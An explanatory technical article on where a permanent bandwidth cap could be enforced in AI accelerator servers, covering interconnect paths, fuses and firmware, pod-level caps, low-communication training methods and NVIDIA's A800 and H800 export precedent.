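# Where in AI server hardware a permanent bandwidth cap can be enforced

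## What does a bandwidth cap limit, and by which paths does data leave an AI chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that large neural networks need. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example. One accelerator is much too small for the biggest models, so operators put several in a server, commonly eight, and connect thousands of servers into a cluster. A bandwidth cap is an upper limit on the data per second that a chip, or a small group of chips, can exchange with others. The cap does not slow the chip's own arithmetic, but it limits how many chips can usefully work on one job. It counts as permanent if the design gives the owner no way to lift it, though the maker may be able to.

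### Why anyone would want one

To train a large model, developers load copies of it onto many groups of chips and feed each group different data. After every step, all the groups share and average the updates they have computed, which is called gradient synchronisation. When a finished model is served to users, a group of chips that holds one copy takes in a question and sends out an answer without exchanging data with other groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, its gradients come to about 1.34 terabytes, which each copy has to send and receive at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model, at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip and two bytes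 per token, needs about 1.4 million bytes per second. They call these estimates imprecise, but the two rates differ by a factor of roughly 100,000, so a tenfold error would hardly matter.

A cap can be set in that gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a "pod", a small group of chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything outside. A pod can still serve a model that fits within it or train a small one. Joining many pods for a large training run would still be possible but very slow, and the paper gives a 100-fold slowdown as an example of what would be sufficient. This depends on current training methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that the contrast between training and running a model is less clear for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model, and for methods that update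 only a small share of the weights. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, could reduce the contrast further.

The proposal came out of the debate on export controls. Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* on 18 January 2024. Its subtitle describes technical solutions that would exempt advanced chips from the US export categories that otherwise cover them. RAND's summary, copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two mechanisms for limiting how buyers use American-designed chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp and his colleagues with first proposing this kind of bandwidth limit, under the name "fixed set", meaning a few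 chips that are tightly connected to each other but hard to network with other chips.

Kulp returned to the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes both the fixed set and an "adjustable cap" that a regulator could raise or lower for each owner. A permanent cap belongs with the fixed set. The paper leaves open where the limit should sit, and lists cluster management software, network switches and AI chips as candidates. Later work has done little to settle this. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and begins by complaining that such mechanisms "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

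### The way out of an eight-chip server

Servers with eight NVIDIA Hopper accelerators (the H100 and its close relatives) have the same layout as newer eight-chip servers, which use faster parts. When one accelerator in such a server computes a block of gradients that another needs, the block starts in the first accelerator's memory, which is in the same package as the chip.

The block first crosses the on-chip network, the wiring and routing logic that connects memory, computing units and the edges of the chip. The network routes the block to an edge according to its destination address. If the address is in a neighbouring accelerator's memory, the block goes towards the ports for NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection between accelerators. If the address belongs to the host (the server's ordinary processor and its memory) or to an add-in device, the block goes towards PCIe, the standard connection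 between an accelerator, the host processor and devices such as network adapters.

At the edge of the chip, the block of data enters a link controller, logic that cuts it into packets, adds addresses and error-checking codes, and holds packets back when the receiver has no room for them. So the controller already regulates the flow of data, for reasons unrelated to governance.

The controller's output is still many bits wide and slow compared with the signal on a cable. A SerDes (serializer/deserializer) converts it into a very fast signal on a single path, and a matching SerDes at the far end converts it back. On Hopper, each NVLink SerDes sends 50 billion symbols per second. Each symbol is one of four voltage levels and so carries two bits, giving 100 gigabits per second. A lane consists of one such serial path in each direction. A link is a bundle of lanes that works as one connection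 between two devices. On Hopper, each link has two lanes, and each accelerator has 18 links.

From here the block can take one of two paths. The first is the scale-up network, a very fast network that joins the accelerators of one server or rack. In the Hopper server it consists of four switch chips, which NVIDIA calls NVSwitches. Each accelerator has five links to each of two switches and four links to each of the other two. A switch receives the packets through its own SerDes, looks up their destination and sends them out on a port that leads to the right accelerator, without the data passing through the host processor.

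The other path runs through PCIe, which has its own controller, SerDes and lanes, to a network adapter, the card or chip that connects the server to the outside network. The PCIe lanes may pass through a small PCIe switch or the host processor on the way. Many adapters can read an accelerator's memory directly, so the data doesn't have to be copied to the host's memory first. The adapter wraps the data in Ethernet or InfiniBand packets, the two common formats in cluster networks, and sends them through another set of SerDes to a cable. The cable leads to the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster. None of this traffic passes through an NVLink controller or an NVSwitch, so a limit on either doesn't affect it.

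AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) adds a third network, the front end, which handles user requests, authentication and access to storage. It often runs through a DPU (data processing unit), a network adapter with processors and software separate from the host's. The front end has a different job from the scale-out network, but both carry packets, which can contain gradients.

### Every exit

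The accelerator package itself has few ways out:

- the scale-up lanes, which are NVLink on NVIDIA's chips;
- the PCIe lanes;
- on some products, a separate link to the host processor (NVIDIA's combined Grace and Hopper module has one that carries 450 gigabytes per second each way);
- slow pins for management and debugging, through which the server reads temperatures or loads new firmware.

The server has more:

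- Scale-up ports that lead out of the box. Each Hopper-generation NVSwitch has 64 ports, and eight accelerators occupy 40 of them on two of the switches and 32 on the other two. This generation of switch also supports external connectors, through which the scale-up network can reach other servers.
- The scale-out adapters, often one for each accelerator.
- The front-end adapter or DPU.
- The management port. It belongs to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board that lets operators restart the server, read its sensors and update its firmware even while the main processor is off.
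- Empty PCIe slots, USB sockets and removable drives, together with whatever somebody adds later.

Rack-sized products routinely use the first of these server exits. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 spreads 72 accelerators over 18 trays and gives each accelerator one link to each of 18 switch chips elsewhere in the rack, so scale-up traffic constantly leaves the tray. The rack's scale-up network therefore always extends beyond a single server, whereas the eight-chip box's stays inside the server unless someone uses the external connectors.

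A server's management port typically runs at 1 gigabit per second, about 1/3,600 of what one Hopper chip can send over NVLink. Even a port this slow can matter if the cap is low. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes throttling each pod's connection to the outside, arrives at the same 1 gigabit per second as the whole allowance for a 72-chip pod. That number comes from an appendix that the company had an AI model generate, and nobody has tested it on hardware. How fast bulk data could get from an accelerator to the management port depends on the connection between the host and the management controller, which differs from server to server and is often slow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored only the main Ethernet adapter and PCIe in their prototype, and say that a complete monitor would have to cover every physical adapter and the management networks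 too. Lucid Computing also wants inspectors to open the machines at least once and look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

### Bits, bytes and directions

Two habits of the trade cause most of the confusion about speed. Network engineers count in bits and accelerator makers mostly in bytes, with eight bits to the byte, and on paper only a small or capital b marks the difference: 800 Gb/s is 100 GB/s. Network engineers also quote the speed in one direction, whereas NVIDIA adds both directions together for NVLink. For one Hopper chip the sum runs as follows:

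- 18 links × 2 lanes × 100 Gb/s = 3,600 Gb/s each way
- 3,600 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 450 GB/s each way
- 450 GB/s × 2 directions = 900 GB/s, the figure NVIDIA advertises

Rubin, the newest generation NVIDIA sells, has four times as much, with Blackwell in between:

| Generation (chip) | Links per chip | Per link, each way | Per chip, each way | Advertised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 18 | 25 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
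| Blackwell (B200) | 18 | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin (R200) | 36 | 50 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |

The number 900 appears twice in that table with two meanings. A cap of "900 GB/s per chip" would require disabling half of a Blackwell chip's links if the rule counts both directions together, but none if it counts each direction separately. The number of links is also ambiguous, so a rule that limits it should define a link. Some descriptions of Rubin give each link 800 Gb/s each way, twice the table's figure, which fits the advertised total only if the chip has 18 links, not 36.

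AMD's Helios rack joins 72 accelerators with 260 TB/s of total scale-up bandwidth and gives each accelerator up to 2.4 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth. The first figure is in terabytes for the whole rack, while the second is in terabits for one chip. Each chip therefore has 3.6 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth, or 1.8 TB/s each way if AMD adds the two directions together as NVIDIA does, and up to 0.3 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth. On that assumption, each chip's scale-up connection is about six times as fast as its scale-out connection. This ratio affects how much a limit on scale-up bandwidth alone can achieve.

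A bandwidth cap also needs a time window over which the rate is averaged. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo test, two servers trained separately for 500 steps at a time and then synchronised. The network carried almost nothing between synchronisations, and traffic jumped to between 0.15 and 0.20 GB/s at each one. A limit in hardware usually has a very short window. A circuit that physically cannot send faster than its limit stretches such a burst out over a longer time, while a rule about the hourly average may let it pass.

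### What holds a setting in place

Some caps would work by leaving out wires. The rest are settings, and how hard a setting is to change depends on what stores it. Five terms cover nearly all the cases.

A register is a small storage cell in a chip. Its contents directly control a circuit, for instance by setting how many lanes a link uses. Most registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so something has to rewrite them every time the chip starts.

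Firmware is the low-level software that a chip, adapter, switch or board controller runs to configure itself, and much of what it does is write to registers. It is stored in memory that an update can overwrite.

Signed firmware carries the maker's cryptographic signature, and the device rejects any version without it. This keeps the owner from installing a home-made version, but the maker, or anyone who obtains the maker's signing key, can still sign a new version that the device will accept.

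A driver is the program a host uses to control a device, and an administrator can change its settings from the operating system. Anyone with an administrator's password can undo a limit set this way with one command.

A fuse is a bit on the chip that can be written once and never reset. Chip makers use fuses to record settings and to disable parts of a chip.

These stores depend on each other, so a fuse does not always make a limit permanent. A fuse that acts directly on the circuit makes the limit as hard to change as the silicon, but if firmware reads the fuse at start-up and sets a register to match, the limit is only as secure as the firmware. Much work in this field therefore goes into controlling which firmware can run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a security module on every high-end AI chip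 that would check for valid, up-to-date firmware and block the chip from operating without it.

### Five tests for a place

The candidate places for a cap range from the SerDes on the chip to the metal box around the server. Asking the same five questions about each place makes them easier to compare.

A bandwidth cap in one component limits only the traffic that passes through it. The two main paths out of an accelerator, direct links to other chips and PCIe to the host processor, share no components after the on-chip network. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who finds the direct links closed could send data over PCIe to the host processor and from there to other accelerators, though more slowly. They suggest adding delay to PCIe as a deterrent. They also note that adapters and switches get information only about the devices directly attached to them, and that a host processor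 lacks information about the cluster as a whole. A cap in one component can therefore slow all the traffic through it, but cannot easily distinguish traffic with permitted devices from traffic with forbidden ones.

Switching off whole links on a Hopper chip reduces its bandwidth in steps of 25 GB/s each way. The last link left on still carries 25 GB/s, which is 200 times what Lucid Computing would allow an entire pod. Logic that paces packets can enforce a cap of almost any size, but the cap then depends on that logic's settings.

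Undoing a bandwidth cap can take anything from a command to a forged firmware image to a laboratory that can alter a finished chip. Whether a cap holds also depends on who is trying to remove it. CNAS distinguishes settings in which the owner is minimally, covertly or openly hostile to the restriction, and warns that makers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A government that has bought ten thousand servers is such an attacker, and it has years to work on them.

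Attacks on a bandwidth cap differ in how many devices one success frees. Resoldering a circuit board frees only that board, and the next one takes the same labour again. A leaked signing key or a firmware flaw frees every device of that model, and the method can spread as a file. Even a limit that attackers must break device by device may not be safe enough. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the chips in a pod can first average their gradients over their own fast connections, so that only the averaged result has to travel to other pods, and a few compromised devices can send it for all the rest. The work needed to evade the limit then grows with the number of pods rather than the number of chips, which favours limits that cover every exit of a pod over limits that leave one weak device in each.

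*Can an outsider check it?* Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software version "trivially spoofable" because the monitor runs on the machines of the operator it monitors. An inspector can count cables and adapters but cannot see a register or a fuse, and for those has to rely on attestation, a report about its own configuration that the chip signs with a secret key. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. For inspectors who cannot visit, O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of a fixed set as an open problem.

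## How low would the cap have to be, and around how many chips?

Proposed bandwidth caps are of two types, which differ greatly in size. A per-chip cap limits each accelerator separately, to hundreds of gigabytes per second. The US export rule of October 2022 set a threshold of this type, covering fast chips that could exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions. A pod cap limits only the traffic between a whole pod and the outside, and may be as low as 1 megabit per second. If 128 chips share 1 Mb/s, each has about 1 KB/s. The export threshold, 300 GB/s in each direction, is about 300 million times higher.

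A per-chip cap mainly slows traffic inside a server, where several chips split the arithmetic of one model layer and exchange partial results many times per step. That makes every large job less efficient, including inference (running a finished model for users). A per-chip cap of 300 GB/s would barely slow gradient synchronisation between pods, which needs only about 1 GB/s per chip on average in the example below. A cap meant to stop training but permit inference has to be far lower and apply to traffic crossing the edge of the pod.

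### Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart work out a pod cap for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta did most of the training on groups of 128 H100 chips, with one copy of the model per group, so Scher and Thiergart use a pod of 128 chips. They try to underestimate the bandwidth needed for training and overestimate the bandwidth needed for inference, to see whether training still needs more under unfavourable assumptions.

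At two bytes per value, the gradients are estimated at 812 GB. Each pod has to send and receive that much at every step. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs to average about 131 GB/s in each direction.

The inference estimate starts from Meta's measurement that 16 chips can read about 5,000 tokens of user input per second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 chips. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and 40,000 tokens per second take 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, or 17 KB/s leaving the 128-chip pod. Training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the higher of these two figures.

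Low-communication training narrows that gap. In DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the total change in its weights. The original experiments used a model of 150 million parameters and 500 steps between exchanges. A later team trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters and got slightly worse results than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold, but only in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. From these results, Scher and Thiergart assume 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times less data in each, which together reduce 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They call the adjustment rough because nobody had shown the two savings combined at that strength.

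Their suggested cap is 1 Mb/s in each direction, or 125 KB/s. This is about 100 times too slow for the compressed training run, but 1.5 times what inference needs.

They offer the number as an illustration, and the inference side is weaker. The throughput figure comes from 16 chips, and larger pods probably handle more tokens per chip, but there is little public data. Techniques such as storing the weights at lower precision raise throughput further. Newer hardware already exceeds the suggested cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB/s, which is eleven times the cap. Compression could bring the pod back under it, since Scher and Thiergart think that tokens would compress to less than one bit each, and at one bit the pod needs only 90 KB/s. Without compression, the cap has to rise with the speed of the pod, which leaves more room for disguised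 training.

### How large a pod

The cap does not limit training inside a pod, so the number of chips in the pod matters as much as the bandwidth limit. A pod needs enough chips to hold the model it serves in memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, but the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Larger pods also serve models more efficiently.

The upper bound depends on what regulators would let one pod train. In Meta's run, each 128-chip pod processed about 21,000 tokens per second. One pod alone would need more than 20 years to process the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta used. At the same efficiency, it could train an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens in about half a year.

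Pod size also restricts where the cap can go. Llama's 128-chip pod spans 16 eight-chip servers, so part of the traffic inside the pod runs over the scale-out network. A limit on every server's network adapter would throttle that traffic too, unless the adapter could distinguish it from traffic to chips outside the pod. If the pod is a 72-chip rack, the scale-up network carries the internal traffic and the adapters mostly carry external traffic, so it is much easier to cap external traffic without slowing the pod itself.

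### Two servers, four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The chips had no NVLink, so even traffic within a server went over PCIe.

The forbidden workloads were fine-tuning runs on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model that activates only part of its network for each token. Each run sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, averaged over five minutes. The training software split each model's weights across both servers and gathered them again at every pass, so this traffic included weights as well as gradients.

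The tests of permitted use covered a text model, an image generator and a video generator. Text traffic averaged around 10 KB/s. Image generation came closest to training traffic, peaking near 700 KB/s while producing one 1024 × 1024 picture every two seconds. Five-second video clips produced less traffic because each clip takes so much computing that the chips rarely send one.

They settled on a hard limit of 1 MB/s for this set-up, eight times Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s. All three permitted uses fit under the higher limit, but the image generator's peaks would exceed the lower one. The result does not carry over to a large pod. If 128 chips made pictures at the same rate per chip, the peaks would reach 20 MB/s or more, above the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart allow for compressed training. Stronger image compression would lower the peaks. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many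 pods to text and supervising the rest more closely.

The DiLoCo test is the most relevant to a permanent cap. With exchanges 500 steps apart, DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected its bursts. This result is the easiest to misread because nobody ran DiLoCo under a hard cap, which would have smoothed out the bursts.

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, so one exchange at two bytes each is 16 GB, which takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 MB/s. How much this slows training depends on how long the 500 steps between exchanges take. At 6.2 seconds per step, as in Meta's large run, they take 52 minutes, and the cap makes training five or six times slower. If a step took 32 seconds, the exchange could run in the background of the next 500 steps and would barely slow training. Both slowdowns are far below the 100-fold slowdown that a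 pod cap aims for, even with DiLoCo running without any compression.

### What low-communication training can do now

Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives simulated bandwidth needs for a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, with five seconds of computing per step:

| Method | Chips busy 50% of the time | Chips busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
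| Ordinary data-parallel training | 17 Gb/s | 37 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.21 Gb/s | 0.59 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.05 Gb/s | 0.15 Gb/s |

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre, whereas ordinary training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower or worse. Simple rounding can shrink the values only so far, though. Cutting each value from 16 bits to 4 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's error on unseen text by 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%.

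The SparseLoCo method gets below that floor by sending only the largest changes. The sender adds what it leaves out to the next update, so little is lost for good. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports timings for a model of 512 million parameters over links of about 300 Mb/s. Within a year, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had used the method for a model with 72 billion parameters (*Covenant-72B*, 2026).

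Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained that model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes (30 steps) and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips computed about 94.5% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the model scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on several other tests and is not a frontier model, but the compression evidently didn't ruin it.

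For each block of 4,096 values, a participant sends 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. For 72 billion parameters, that makes about 2 GB per exchange. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumed limits of 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down per node, because the upload alone would take more than two minutes. The volume is a safer guide to the bandwidth needed than those link speeds. Sending 2 GB over 20 minutes of computing takes only about 13 Mb/s outbound.

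Under a 1 Mb/s cap, those 2 GB would take 4.4 hours to leave the pod, about 13 times as long as the computing between exchanges. Receiving would take longer still, because each participant downloads the updates of all the others. With 19 others, that is 37 GB, which would take three and a half days. So the cap would still stop this run as its organisers designed it, mainly by slowing downloads.

That protection may not last. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) let each copy of the model exchange compressed parameters with a few partners, which change each round. With two partners and updates the size of Covenant's, an exchange would take about nine hours each way at 1 Mb/s, however many pods took part. They have shown results only for a small model, with 134 million parameters and 32 copies in the comparison with other methods. Exchanging less often would reduce traffic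 further, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes how the copies then drift apart between exchanges and the results get worse.

Covenant's settings cut the data sent during training by a factor of about 2,200 compared with sending two-byte gradients at every step, so practice has not yet reached the factor of 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart assume. Nobody has shown that the same settings would work for DeepSeek-R1. If they did, training would need about 61 MB/s per pod and inference 1.4 MB/s, and the ratio between the two would fall from roughly 100,000 to about 40.

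*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls the long-term usefulness of limits on chip networking "increasingly questionable", based on an earlier DeepMind result that cut the bandwidth needed for training a hundredfold. It proposes using such limits only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing. This seems right for caps of a gigabit per second or more, because Lucid Computing's allowance for a 72-chip pod would hardly have slowed Covenant's participants. A 1 Mb/s cap would still slow training, but not reliably by a factor of 100.

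Covenant is also relevant to pod size. On average, 17 participants contributed to each update, using about 135 chips in total if each used eight. A single pod of 128 B200s could have trained nearly the same model in nearly the same time without sending any data outside the pod.

### Splitting the model between pods

So far every pod has held a complete copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, one pod computes the first layers and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to a second pod that computes the next layers. For each token in Llama 3.1 405B, the first pod sends 16,384 16-bit numbers and, during training, receives as many back. Together these take about 31,000 times as many bits as the 17 that identify the token. That ratio is large, but much smaller than the 1.5 million for uncompressed gradients.

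Scher and Thiergart test this route with a hypothetical developer who claims to run inference on 128 pods of 128 H100s but secretly trains one enormous model across all of them. They assume, in the developer's favour, that the model has only 5,000 activations per token. At 125 KB/s, 12.5 tokens per second can pass from one pod to the next. A further 100-fold saving would raise that to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run. They add that larger models make the route somewhat easier, because the number of activations per token grows more slowly than the model.

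Researchers have since begun compressing this traffic too. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi et al., 2026) combines such compression with SparseLoCo, so that participants with too little hardware for a whole model can form one copy together. *Agora* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, with compression both between copies and between the parts of each copy. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) compresses the traffic created by dividing a long text among several chips. In its tests, an 800-million-parameter model trained over 300 Mb/s links matched the quality of training on a 100 Gb/s network. Without compression, the slower links made training more than 20 times slower. But 300 Mb/s is 300 times the suggested cap, and the models are small. For now, exchanging compressed updates between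 full copies is the greater threat to a pod cap.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, so a developer could keep the weight updates inside one pod and use all the others to generate attempts. Those pods would send out text and scores at rates the cap is meant to allow.

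In return, they need updated weights. Sending a full copy of a large model at 1 Mb/s takes far too long, but a developer can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The developer then sends only the added weights. If these amount to 0.1% of a 405-billion-parameter model, they come to 810 MB, which takes 1.8 hours to send at 1 Mb/s.

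Scher and Thiergart see a similar problem in synthetic data, where models write the text on which later models train. If generating that text came to take up most of the compute used in training, a pod cap would leave most of the work at full speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work, so there is no measurement to check the arithmetic against. Work of this kind is probably a more serious gap in the cap than DiLoCo, since it requires no further progress in compression. The update step still has to fit in one pod, so smaller pods would help.

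### Getting the model into the pod

A pod has to receive a model before it can serve it. Llama 3.1 405B is 812 GB, which would take about 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s and more than nine days at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's compliant text run exceeded their threshold while its model was loading. A permanent cap therefore needs some exception for loading, such as equipment that briefly lifts the cap, or separate limits for inbound and outbound traffic.

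Separate inbound and outbound limits suit the traffic because loading a model is almost entirely inbound, while gradient synchronisation needs both directions. With 10 Gb/s inbound, the model loads in about 11 minutes, and a slow outbound limit can still delay gradient synchronisation. Scher and Thiergart suggest setting the limit in each direction to match the pod's declared work, with a very low outbound limit for a pod that mostly generates long answers.

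The outbound limit then has to provide nearly all of the slowdown. A fast inbound connection removes the download problem that would have stopped Covenant, and it lets a reinforcement-learning developer refresh the weights in every pod as often as needed. A 1 Mb/s outbound limit would slow Covenant's updates only about 13-fold. At 17 KB/s, the rate that Scher and Thiergart calculate for a 128-chip pod's answers, one update would take 32 hours to send, nearly 100 times the 20 minutes spent computing it. But a limit set at that rate leaves an honest operator no spare capacity, and an eight-chip pod like Covenant's would need even less bandwidth for its answers.

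### Why removing lanes cannot do it

Removing data lanes can bring a chip below a per-chip limit of hundreds of gigabytes per second, but it cannot produce a limit of 1 Mb/s without cutting the connection altogether. A single NVLink lane on a Hopper chip carries 100 Gb/s each way, which is 100,000 times a 1 Mb/s cap and enough to send one of Covenant's 2 GB updates in less than a fifth of a second. Running lanes at a lower speed isn't enough either, because a single PCIe lane at the standard's original, slowest speed still carries about 2 Gb/s, or 2,000 times the cap.

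## Can a chip's data lanes be switched off for good?

A maker can permanently switch off a lane with a fuse that acts directly on the lane's circuit, or by leaving that lane's wire out of the chip's package. The owner would then need laboratory work on each chip to get the lane back. Even one lane is too fast for a pod cap, so removing lanes can only keep a chip below a limit of hundreds of gigabytes per second or close an exit completely. The one large precedent is the A800 and H800, accelerators that NVIDIA sold in China with reduced NVLink bandwidth.

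### How a maker disables part of a finished chip

Chip makers routinely disable parts of a chip permanently, mostly to save money. A chip as large as the H100 rarely leaves the factory without a defect. The full design has 144 processor blocks, and the H100s in eight-chip servers use 132 of them, so NVIDIA can still sell a chip with a few faulty blocks. Chip makers also disable working parts so they can sell one design as several products.

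Chipmakers decide what to disable when they test the chip. A machine checks each chip on the silicon wafer and again in its package, and records which blocks work. It then writes the result into a small array of fuses, along with the chip's serial number and other settings. The usual fuse is a microscopic strip of conductor whose resistance is permanently raised by a strong pulse of current. Another type starts as an insulator, and a high voltage permanently makes it conduct.

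When the chip powers up, a small fixed circuit reads the fuse array before any processor on the chip starts. It measures each fuse, converts the result to a 0 or a 1, and sends the bits to storage cells, called latches, near the circuits they control. The latches hold the bits until the power goes off.

A designer can have the latch disable a lane by cutting power to the SerDes, stopping its clock or holding it in reset. A weaker option is to mark the link as absent so that software doesn't try to use it, although the SerDes could still run.

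In a directly gated design, a logic gate sits between the lane's control register and the lane. The gate lets the "on" signal through only if the fuse bit permits it, so otherwise the lane stays off even if firmware sets the register to "on". In designs without this gate, firmware reads the fuse value and sets the register to match, so different firmware could set it differently. In 2010, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card found they could switch disabled processing units back on by installing the firmware of the faster HD 6970. A directly gated lane looks the same from the outside as one that firmware leaves off.

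Even direct gating can sometimes be bypassed. A design may include a test register that replaces the fuse value in the latch, so that engineers debugging a new chip can try settings without writing fuses. To make the limit permanent, the maker has to disable that override before sale, usually with another fuse, and close any test port that can load values into the latches.

Whether a disabled lane can be turned back on also depends on how the fuses encode its state. If a written fuse means "lane off", nobody can turn the lane on by writing more fuses, but a fault that makes the whole array read as zeros would do it. The opposite encoding is safe from that fault, but it lets anyone who can reach the writing circuit enable the lane. Using two fuses per lane solves both problems at almost no extra cost. The circuit enables the lane only if the pair reads 0-1, and the maker writes 1-0 to disable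 it. The lane then stays off if someone writes the remaining fuse, which gives 1-1, or if the readout fails, which gives 0-0.

### Lanes without a wire

A chip sits on a package substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the tiny contacts under the chip to larger contacts on the outside of the package. If the maker leaves out the substrate wiring for a lane, that lane's SerDes may still work, but its signal can't leave the package. No firmware, password or signing key can change that. The maker needs a second substrate design, which is much cheaper than a second chip design. It can decide late in production which chips get that substrate.

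Missing wiring is also easier to inspect than a fuse. An X-ray of a sample package can show which connections exist, if the inspector has a drawing or an unrestricted package for comparison. With a fuse, an inspector can test whether a lane works today but has to trust the maker's account of what keeps it off.

A maker could go further and leave the SerDes out of the silicon. That requires months of extra engineering and new manufacturing masks, which can cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip. The expense looks prohibitive for a small export market but modest under an international agreement that covers most new chips. If the redesign cost $30 million and the maker sold a million chips, it would add $30 to the cost of each.

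All these methods remove a lane regardless of what it carries or what it connects to. They are not enough for PCIe, because the host processor needs some PCIe lanes to deliver the model and the users' requests to the accelerator, and even one lane is too fast for a pod cap. Fuses and missing wires can therefore stop data from leaving a pod over its scale-up links, but something else has to limit what leaves over PCIe.

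### The A800 and the H800

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Department of Commerce's export control agency, released a rule that required a licence to export certain fast chips to China. The main entry covered chips with both a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions, and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

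NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a score of about 5,000 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. A chip below either threshold fell outside the entry. NVIDIA slowed the links, which mainly affects jobs that run on several chips, whereas slower arithmetic would have made the chip worse at nearly every task. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was selling a 400 GB/s version in China, called the A800. The company said the chip met the US government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

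That wording follows the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated bandwidth. A chip limited only by a driver setting that an administrator could lift with a command would still have been covered.

The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, confirms that its NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s, down from 900, and not near 300 as some early reports said. DeepSeek had good reason to know, since it trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 also has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need much more than AI does. This second cut may have been made because the 2022 rule defined a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit performance.

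On both generations a full NVLink link carries 50 GB/s, counting both directions, so 400 GB/s equals exactly eight links:

| Chip | NVLink links at full speed | NVLink, both directions | PCIe, both directions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12 | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 664 GB/s |
| A800 | 8 (inferred) | 400 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 464 GB/s |
| H100 | 18 | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s |
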